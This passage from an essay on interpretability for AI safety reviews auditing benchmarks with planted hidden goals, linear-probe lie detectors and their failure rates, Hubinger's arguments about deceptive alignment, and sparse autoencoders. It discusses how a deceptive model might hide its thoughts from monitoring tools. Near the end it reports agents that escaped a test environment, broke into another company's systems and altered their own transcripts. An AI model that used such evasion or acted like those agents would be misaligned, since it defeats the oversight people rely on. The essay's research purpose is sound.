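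This is a good result for auditing but little evidence about interpretability, since the auditors relied on what the models wrote and did. The test was also easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The researchers proposed next testing saboteurs that hide their motives, or that recognise a test and behave well during it, which would be harder to catch.

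### What looking inside the model added

Segerie argued in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done another way. Researchers can now test this claim directly for auditing by giving the same auditor different tools.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty and quiet opposition to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could always chat with the model. It ended each investigation with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation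 counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which were behavioural, raised this above 50%. They used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, ran them all on the target, and gave the agent the results. Interpretability tools had mixed results and helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit.

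Even 50% is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was true. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the scores measure how often the agent found it, not how often it would wrongly report one in a model that had none. The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, so it is hard to apply a single success rate to flaws that arise by accident.

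Behavioural testing has found one problem of the kind that the rifle example suggested would require looking inside the model. A model gave unfailingly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who didn't know about the trigger would see nothing odd. A tool prompted the model to write users' messages, and some of these began by saying that the user worked at Anthropic, a trigger no tester had thought of. When the tool sent those messages back, the model responded with effusive praise, and the agent noticed the difference.

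Interpretability did best on the model that opposed AI regulation. For one group of models with this behaviour, the agent never found it by chatting, but found it 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. A sparse autoencoder also helped. Its most active features across 50 generic prompts included clusters related to AI governance and regulatory frameworks, so the agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions on the subject and confirmed this by asking follow-up questions.

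These averages support Segerie's claim fairly well, but the claim is a less convincing reason to leave interpretability out of an audit. An auditor doesn't know in advance which flaw is present, so a tool with a mediocre average is still worth including if it finds something that the others always miss.

The averages may also understate what the tools can do. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the tools' output separately and found that it often contained good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent sometimes tried an effective tool five or ten times and then went back to chatting, or failed to pick out the few relevant features from a long list. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for an incidental quirk. A better auditor might get more from the same tools, though it might also get more from the behavioural ones.

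In a replication of Anthropic's 2025 game, interpretability provided a clue where behavioural methods had failed. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model with the hidden objective on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more effectively not to confess. The two sampling tricks that had worked on the original model revealed almost nothing, as did automated questioning, even when the questioner already knew the objective. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model, which had never seen the invented documents describing the biases, contained a feature that became active whenever the rebuilt model exploited one of those biases. The feature responded to out-of-place film recommendations, needless decimals and unprompted encouragement to vote, and also to the documents themselves.

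An auditor would hope to find a single feature linking such unrelated habits. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. They ranked features by their activity on the data used to train the behaviour, and picked this one from the top 20. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not run a blind game with the new model, and were unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the hidden goal.

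## Detecting deception from the inside

Nanda's discussion group ranked auditing for deception one place above auditing in general, and Hubinger thought most of the existential risk from AI came from deceptive alignment. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger explained the problem with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher. A child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who want to please the child and will falsely report that all is well. Others are schemers, who want the business for their own ends and do everything right until they have control.

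A sycophantic model is dishonest, but only the schemer corresponds to deceptive alignment. Hubinger called the schemer and the saint "behaviorally indistinguishable" during training. They differ only in why they behave well, which depends on what happens inside the model, so deception became the central case for interpretability. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Segerie called deception the field's main focus but argued that other methods would probably deal with it better.

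### A lower bar than a full audit

To certify that a model has no flaw, researchers must rule out a flaw in every part of it. To show that it is deceptive, they may need to find only one incriminating part. That is why Nanda thought random inspections might be enough. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a model's components take part in deception, and that a researcher who looks at one of these recognises it with probability $q$. The chance that $n$ random inspections turn up at least one is

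$$1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

If 0.1% of components take part in the deception and researchers recognise every one they see, inspecting 1,000 components at random will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Inspecting 3,000 raises the probability to 95%. The probability doesn't depend on the model's size, so a sample of 3,000 would work as well for a model with a billion components as for one with a million, and would take far less work than a full audit.

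These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If researchers recognise only one in ten of the relevant components, the chance of success with 1,000 inspections falls from 63% to about 10%. If instead only one component in a million takes part, it falls to 0.1%.

Hubinger gave reasons to doubt both assumptions in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. The deception might be in parts of the model that researchers can't yet read. It might also arise from interactions between parts that look harmless on their own, so inspecting more of them one at a time would not help.

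Deception in a language model may be a pattern in its behaviour with no shared internal cause, which would leave no particular component to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrated this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's line of attack. An opponent could notice the habit and prepare for it, but the program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one comes separately out of its search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues didn't think this exact mechanism very plausible for language models. Detection would be easier if some feature had to be active whenever the model deceives, but whether such a feature exists is an empirical question.

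Researchers would also have to distinguish components that carry out deception from components that only represent it. A language model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so an honest model would have one too.

### Whether a model could hide its thoughts

Nanda's comparison with mind-reading aliens rested on the idea that training gives a deceptive model a lot of practice at producing outputs that look good, but none at thinking in ways that an interpretability tool would misread.

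A later commenter on the list thought the comparison should be reversed, with a very capable model as an adult whose mind is open to a group of five-year-olds, the human researchers. The adult would have a pretty good idea of how to get around them. The better comparison depends partly on what the model knows about the tools. Hubinger thought that developers might be able to keep details of specific tools out of the training data, but that a large language model would almost certainly learn that such tools exist.

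Hubinger's own reply to the asymmetry was that a model may not need to know how its thoughts are encoded. It could adopt a policy such as "don't think about deception very often". Or it could commit to acting aligned until something very strange happens and only then reconsidering, perhaps recording the commitment in a database it can consult later. Until then, its thoughts would be much like those of an aligned model, and even a tool that read them perfectly would find little wrong. The strategy works against tools that monitor a model's thoughts on a sample of inputs, but a complete reading of the system could reveal the commitment, which would still have to exist in the weights or the database.

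Hubinger compared this with people and lie detectors. He guessed that people could learn to fool any lie detector built with present-day neuroscience, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. The analogy is imperfect, because researchers have much better access to a model's neurons than to a person's, but a model may also have more control over its own thinking.

For similar reasons, Hubinger expected a deceptive model to be harder to deal with than gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Gradient descent can also defeat a transparency tool if developers train a model to pass the tool's checks, but it is a simple process that works in small, local steps, and researchers might learn to understand each step. A deceptive model could plan as well as a person, or better. Hubinger acknowledged that gradient descent has some advantages, since it acts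 on the weights directly and training generally uses far more computing power than running the model.

If even very good tools work only on models that are not trying to evade them, researchers have to know that a model is not deceptive before they can trust what the tools show.

### Stopping deception before it develops

Matthew Barnett had described a related weakness in 2019. In Barnett's account, a transparency tool turns a model into a description, which an overseer reads to judge whether the model would deceive. The description has to be much simpler than the model to be useful, so the tool must leave things out.

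Barnett's example was an image classifier that recognises cars and processes dark and bright scenes differently. The tool omits this difference because it looks like a harmless way to cope with lighting. But the model has inferred that its developers will deploy it at night, and it uses darkness as the signal to stop behaving well. An overseer as intelligent as the model could still miss the deception, because the tool left out the evidence. A tool that could identify which details mattered could also report whether the model was deceptive, making the overseer unnecessary. Barnett suggested training a deception checker directly on models instead, but conceded that this was not possible if the overseer was a person.

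Hubinger agreed that there was little hope of catching a fully deceptive model that was trying to fool the tools, but did not think the tools had to catch one. Developers who used them throughout training would only have to prevent such a model from developing, which is much easier if deception develops gradually. This doesn't help if a model learns to deceive well between checks. Barnett accepted that monitoring all of training would make detection much safer, but thought that inspecting a finished model could also work unless the model was much smarter than the overseer.

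Researchers can intervene early through what Hubinger called precursor checking, which means looking for something a model needs in order to become deceptive. The standard example is a long planning horizon. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training for the sake of something it can do afterwards, so it has to take later outcomes into account. If researchers can show that a model plans only a short way ahead, they can rule out deception without having to look for it directly. The model they examine would also have no reason to hide anything yet, so they would not need to know in advance whether their tools can be trusted.

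The check fails if deception does not require the precursor. Hubinger noted that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself, so that together they would act much like a single model with a long horizon. Such a model would pass the check and could still be deceptive.

A precursor to deception can also be too common to be useful. Long-range planning, for example, does not show that a model is deceptive, and developers want it in agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised. A rule against it would exclude many of the models they most want to build.

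### From circuits to probes

Nanda's entry on deception imagined researchers identifying circuits and features. Most of the detectors that researchers have built since are simpler. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, and flags the model's answer if $s$ is above a threshold. Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by fitting the probe to labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers. The result doesn't explain how the model deceives, but it is very cheap to run. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a simple, boring technique that actually works.

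In 2025 a team including Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill trained linear probes on contrasting pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, then tested the probes on other cases of strategic deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

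The team also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026), they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold and put the corrected figure at 73.2%. If deception were rare, most of the flagged answers would be honest. For example, if 100 answers in 100,000 were deceptive, the probes would catch about 73 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest answers.

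A probe with a high AUROC can still miss much of the deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The deceptive agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what the Gemini agents had done. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the records rather than in the Gemini models' own activations.

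Nanda was already sceptical that such tools could become highly reliable. In May 2025 he published *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, which rejected a view he had once held. He accepted that faking thoughts seems harder than faking behaviour, but argued that people who relied on this were ignoring equally serious problems with interpretability. Researchers miss things because of superposition and errors in existing tools. They may find evidence of deception, but showing that a model contains none is much harder, and Nanda did not know whether that would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

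One commenter suggested that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another replied that researchers had so far tried to explain only tiny parts of models, and that no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of its part. Nanda thought that running only the understood part might help if it could be made practical, but worried that something dangerous could emerge from many pieces that each made sense on their own.

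Nanda said he would be "shocked" if linear probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and unfamiliar kinds of data. He did not think behavioural tests would be highly reliable against superintelligent systems either, and favoured combining imperfect methods.

### The shortage of good examples

When Barnett proposed training a deception checker in 2019, one reader asked what examples the checker would learn from, and why it would then work on the models that mattered. Smith and colleagues concluded in 2025 that researchers still lacked suitable examples even for testing a detector. They focused on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make somebody believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

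Some apparent deception may be just a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers could test for strategic deception by changing the model's representation of the other person's beliefs and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

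In other examples, the model may be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, a widely used test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own stiff posture and adrenaline, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model knows it is writing fiction, it may have no intent to deceive for a detector to find.

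A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to admit that it wasn't. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its claim to be Qwen would be a mistake rather than a lie.

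A common way to label a model's responses as deceptive or honest is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't show that a detector would find deception that someone reading the text would miss. Finding such deception was the original reason for looking inside the model.

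Smith and colleagues also considered a broader target, which was to detect any statement that the model believes to be false. Such a detector could still expose a scheming model, because an investigator could ask the model whether it had a hidden goal and check whether it believed its denial. Researchers would still need to establish what the model believed, but lies are easier to produce for testing than strategic deception. The main experiments of 2026 studied lies.

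### Lies that models learned in training

A detector that works on one kind of lie often fails on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail this way on Liars' Bench, a collection of different types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes. Using the single best probe across all types of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while using the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108. Someone looking for an unknown form of deception would not know which probe to choose.

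Further training can also break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment on four models that underwent reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that did not use the probe. Afterwards, the probe's average AUROC on kinds of data it had not been fitted to was 0.376, worse than guessing. Nanda's asymmetry is a reason to think that a model won't learn to evade a tool that has no role in its training. But the tool may stop working anyway, because training for other purposes can change how the model represents things.

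The paper's experiments suggest that the information may still be there. Truth probes fitted only on cases where the model complied with a request for the truth scored near zero when it lied, getting the answer almost exactly backwards. In the compliant cases, the true answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could learn to follow either. Probes fitted on both compliant and deceptive cases scored a perfect 1.

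Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies learned in training. Many earlier test models may not have been lying, since a model can learn to give a false answer without believing it is false. The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose chains of thought showed that they held a belief they were hiding, and checked that the belief carried over to new tasks. One model believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a first-person sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when the user asked.

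The researchers compared four detectors. One was a language model that read the chain of thought, one used the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, and two were probes. On prompted lies, across 31 models of very different sizes, all four tended to work better on more capable models. On the trained lies, median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 for the three detectors that did not read the chain of thought. Guessing would score 0.50. The detector that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs.

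Cooney and colleagues judged a weak hope for lie detectors plausible and a strong one well out of reach. The weak hope is that the detectors will be useful alongside other auditing methods, even if they only pick up something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they will justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

Four months later, probes did much better on several of the same models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the conversation itself showed whether a statement was false. In many of them, an assistant gives a right or wrong answer and then says whether it answered accurately. The researchers then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about goals it had and goals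 it didn't have, and collected its denials.

The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% on a model that secretly underperformed at maths. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. A probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, which nobody could have done from the denials alone. According to the 2022 argument, looking inside a model should help in cases like this.

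The result is less impressive for two reasons. First, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that the model's chain of thought had revealed. The probes did not see the chain of thought, but the test still provides little evidence about models that never write such thoughts down. Second, a simpler method did equally well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, and required no access to the model's activations.

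Probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed agents to carry out a secret side task during ordinary work, and compared probes with language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model. The difference was larger when false alarms had to be rare. On one large model, with 1% of innocent steps flagged, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began, at a fraction of the cost.

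Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that the maths model did not believe it had the hidden goal when they asked about it, so the low score there may not reflect a flaw in the probe. The AUROC rose to 93% once they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built the eighth model to study this kind of dependence on context. If its instructions described the user as a business customer, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied doing so. If they described the user as being on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggested that the model might not believe it had the goal when talking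 to free users, in which case the denial was not a lie. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing, however well the probe worked.

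## Listing every feature and ruling out the dangerous ones

A probe that flags a false statement shows that a model lied in one conversation. A developer deciding whether to release the model would like to know something much stronger: that it has no hidden goal that could surface in any conversation. The same difference applies to a model's parts. Let $C$ be the set of a model's components, and let $P(c)$ mean that component $c$ has some property, such as taking part in deception. By studying a single component $c_0$, researchers can find out whether $P(c_0)$ is true. To rule the property out, they need

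$$\text{for every } c \in C:\ \text{not } P(c)$$

Hubinger distinguished best-case transparency questions, such as "What does this attention head do?", from worst-case ones, such as "Does this model contain an optimiser anywhere?" He considered alignment mainly a worst-case problem, because a model is safe only if no part of it is dangerous. Some worst-case questions are about properties, such as deceptive alignment, that researchers would recognise if they saw them but don't have an input to trigger.

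### Hubinger's eight levels

In strategy games, a tech tree shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. Hubinger drew one for interpretability in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, published in June 2022. Hubinger wanted interpretability tools because developers who can't see how training changes a model's internal structure have to get that structure right on the first try, and he was very sceptical that people could.

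| Level | What researchers can establish | Works on deceptive models? | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What individual parts of a trained model do | No | |
| 2 | How and why those parts develop during training | No | 1 |
| 3 | What individual parts do, with tools that stay accurate when developers train on their output | No | 2 |
| 4 | Whether a property occurs anywhere in a trained model | No | 1, and probably easiest through 3 |
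| 5 | Why such a property developed during training | No | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Whether a property occurs anywhere, with tools that stay accurate when developers train on their output | No | 3 and 5 |
| 7 | Whether a property develops anywhere in a model, and why | Yes | 5 |
| 8 | The same as level 6 | Yes | 6 and 7 |

The table combines two kinds of progress. The first is understanding training better, and eventually having tools that still work when they are used in training. The second is being able to analyze more, from single parts of a model to whole models and then to models that try to evade the tools. Hubinger expected the first kind to be easier. He also thought researchers would solve pieces of several levels at once, so the levels are less separate than they look in the table.

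In 2022 nearly all the results were at level 1, where Hubinger saw no obstacle except scale. More researchers using the same methods might be enough to understand the main parts of one important model, though doing this quickly for any model would require automation. At level 2, researchers had found that almost all transformer language models change abruptly during training, when induction heads form. There were essentially no results at level 3. A few projects counted towards level 4, such as an attempt to locate where GPT stores particular facts, but that method worked only for facts that researchers already knew how to elicit.

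Tools at levels 4 and 5 would give an auditor a reliable way to find any misalignment, but only in models that aren't trying to hide it. Suppose that of 100 models a developer might train, 70 are aligned, 20 are misaligned without being deceptive, and 10 are deceptive. A perfect level-4 tool rejects the 20 openly misaligned models but misses the deceptive ones. Of the 80 models that pass, 10 are deceptive, so a model that passes has a 12.5% chance of being deceptive, up from 10% before the test. The developer would need a level-7 tool to identify which of the 80 are deceptive.

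Hubinger called level 6 the tipping point, at which solving alignment would be "solidly within reach". The tools at this level don't work on deceptive models either, but developers could combine them with precursor checking, by training a model from early on to lack something that deception requires. That would give them reason to believe the model had never become deceptive, which levels 4 and 5 can't provide. They would still have to know which internal properties to ask for, but Hubinger thought working that out was easier than building the tools.

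Four years later, researchers are still well short of level 4, which requires tools that reliably find a property in any non-deceptive model. In AuditBench, an agent using the best tools found the planted behaviour in little more than half of its investigations.

### Enumerative safety

Three months after Hubinger's post, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described what they considered the most promising path to a worst-case claim. If researchers could list all of a model's features, they could check the list and say that certain circuits do not exist in the model. They might also find problems that nobody had thought to look for, because the list would in a sense cover everything the network does. Researchers came to call this hope enumerative safety.

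The list would be easy to make if each neuron stood for one feature, because researchers could go through the neurons one by one, as they could in the early layers of InceptionV1. Superposition prevents this, and Elhage and colleagues built small networks to show how.

One of them receives five features as numbers $x_1, \dots, x_5$, squeezes them into two dimensions, and tries to recover all five:

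$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction the network uses for one feature. In two dimensions, only two features can have directions at right angles to each other. When all the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

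The pentagon works because the features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If all the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and about −0.81 for the other two. The maximum in the formula removes the negative values, and a suitable constant $b$ removes the small positive ones. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the measurement is only about 0.19 for each of them and about 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive but lies between them. The network can store more features this way, at the risk of such errors.

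Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also have many rare features to store. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models had stored information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens of text.

A feature in superposition is a direction, and even two dimensions contain infinitely many directions, so researchers can't find the features by testing them all. Superposition also makes simple checks for manipulation unreliable, such as comparing a model's activations with those from known examples of deception. Unrelated features can point in partly similar directions, so a match might come from a feature that has nothing to do with deception.

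Elhage and colleagues treated listing the features and undoing superposition as the same problem, because researchers with a complete set of feature directions could unfold the activations into those of a larger network with one feature per neuron. They saw two main ways to solve it, which could be combined.

Developers could train models that have no superposition. Penalizing activations was enough to do this in toy networks, but the networks then made larger errors. A language model might perform much worse without superposition, which may let it behave like a much larger model. Superposition appeared abruptly in the toy networks as features became rarer, which gave some hope that it could be completely absent under some conditions. *Toy Models of Superposition* also suggests that mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each input, might need less superposition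 because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

The other way was to train the model as usual and work out the directions afterwards. This would not harm performance, but training would no longer help to separate the features, and researchers would not know how many to look for. For a large language model, they might start from a table of activations with a column for each of millions of neurons and a row for each of billions of tokens. They might then try to explain the table with a thousand times as many features as neurons.

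### Sparse dictionaries

Most later work took the second way. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $h$. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. A common form of training minimises

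$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations. The second rewards using few features at a time, which should favour the model's own features over arbitrary mixtures of them. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and the value of $\lambda$, so the number of features and the level of detail depend partly on these choices.

The method worked better than many people had expected. By 2024 Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features for abstract behaviours such as sycophancy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and reported on a new "turn-averaged" version. For enumerative safety, though, the features a dictionary leaves out matter most.

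One test is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's copy and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reports that inserting a leading autoencoder at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Published papers made the damage look smaller because they reported prediction error on a linear scale. Lowering the error from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more computing power than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5, so an increase of 0.5 is much worse for a good model than for a poor one. Studying circuits would require autoencoders at several layers at once, and their errors could add up.

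In reply, the commenter leogao largely agreed, but also wanted to judge autoencoders by how well people could explain when each feature becomes active. Nanda thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do accurately and said that researchers did not know how to measure the quality of an autoencoder. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful even with large errors. That is reasonable for an auditor who wants clues. In the rebuilt auditing game, the feature that linked film recommendations with needless decimals would be a good lead even if the dictionary missed much else. A safety case built on a complete list can't tolerate such errors, because if the dictionary describes a model with a hundredth of the computing power, the missing parts may include the abilities that make the real model dangerous.

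A dictionary can also include features that the model doesn't use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places it searched. Similarly, sparse autoencoders, probes and other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives and state how uncertain it is. Without such tests, a readable label is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

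### What a complete list would leave open

Suppose that a model has 100 dangerous features and that a method misses each of them 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 100 is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

To find all of them with 99% probability, the method could miss each one only about 0.01% of the time. Finding 99% of features would be a great success for almost any scientific purpose.

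In practice, the misses would probably not be independent. An autoencoder learns mostly from what is common in its data, so it would tend to miss rare features together. Segerie gave the example of a model with a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. An autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would not find any feature for deception, and the list would make the model look safe.

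Even a perfect list of single features says little about what they do together. A million features form

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 999{,}999}{2} \approx 500 \text{ billion}$$

pairs. A thousand people who each checked one pair per second without a break would need almost 16 years, and the number of triples is more than 300,000 times as large. Many of these pairs never interact, and researchers who understood the connections between features could skip them. By then, however, they would be reverse engineering the model's circuits, which is a much larger job than making a list.

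Segerie's 2023 critique called enumerative safety doomed from the start, mainly because asking whether a single feature is dangerous is a badly posed question. The danger depends on how features combine. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a system that would use a gun or to one that warns people about them. Similarly, the danger of a molecule is hard to predict from its atoms. The abilities that worry safety researchers are also made of ordinary parts. A model that is aware of its own situation needs to represent the date, its location and what its users want, and removing any of these would make it less useful. Some behaviour also depends on things outside the network. If a model follows instructions in a book, the features that describe its next action are partly in the book.

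Elhage and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In a footnote they wrote that showing a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour "isn't quite what we want", because any model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. They hoped for subtler claims, for example that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. Such claims would resolve the gun example, since a gun detector with no connection to the choice of actions is harmless. They would not resolve the problem of situational awareness, because no single feature there is suspicious and researchers would not know which connections to rule out.

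Segerie had two further reasons. The field still had no settled definition of a feature, so nobody could say what a complete list would contain. Researchers had also already tried labelling the neurons of vision models automatically, but this had not changed how anyone made those models safer.

In a later review, Segerie was surprised by the success of sparse autoencoders and thought the original post had been too confident and that enumerative safety might be achievable. But Segerie still couldn't see how to turn a dictionary of features into a safety argument. The autoencoders reproduced only about 65% of the variance in a model's activations, and Anthropic had applied them to Sonnet rather than to its larger model, Opus. Some features might be spread over several layers or be beyond human knowledge, since language models already predict text better than people do. And labeling a feature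 as being about lying would still not establish whether the model was lying or only representing the concept of lying.

### Steiner's case for modest ambitions

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected to the more basic idea of translating a network in detail. In *Take 1*, subtitled *We're not going to reverse-engineer the AI*, Steiner (2022) argued that any safety plan that depends on turning a network into fine-grained pseudocode should have very modest ambitions, even if the plan is only to audit a system that might already be safe.

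In a reply to the post, Nanda discussed the alternative that developers should have good abstract arguments, before starting a training run, about whether the resulting AI will be aligned. Such arguments would make interpretability work easier. If an argument depended only on how far ahead the model plans, for example, researchers could look for planning and ignore the model's knowledge of chemistry or French grammar.

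This greatly reduces the work, but researchers still have to rule out the worst case. To confirm that a model never plans far ahead, they have to show that no part of it does long-range planning, including the parts they had decided to ignore. The alternative therefore makes detailed translation unnecessary only if a narrower tool can search the whole model for one property, which is roughly Hubinger's level 4.

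### The turn away from complete understanding

By the end of 2025, some of the people who had worked hardest on complete understanding had stopped making it their main goal. That December, the Google DeepMind team led by Nanda explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that seem to directly block a good outcome from advanced AI. It chose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage over others. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described testing progress on proxy tasks, measurable problems in current models that stand in for the safety problems of later ones.

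One reason was that the methods did not suit the models that now mattered. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the DeepMind team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models that act as agents in complicated environments and reason at length, whereas the classic circuits explained how a network recognises a curve or copies a word.

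Henry connects this with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents, although the agents had looked for ways to edit their own records. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Judging by the published reports, nobody examined what the model had been computing. Such an investigation needs to explain one decision in one episode, which is a best-case question, but the tools were not ready even for that.

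Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued full understanding for longer than anyone. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at a higher level than individual components. Breaking a model down completely had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gave a separate reason for the shift, that other safety work now urgently needs interpretability. Developers want to know why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up what they did. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative, because newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than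 earlier Claude models.

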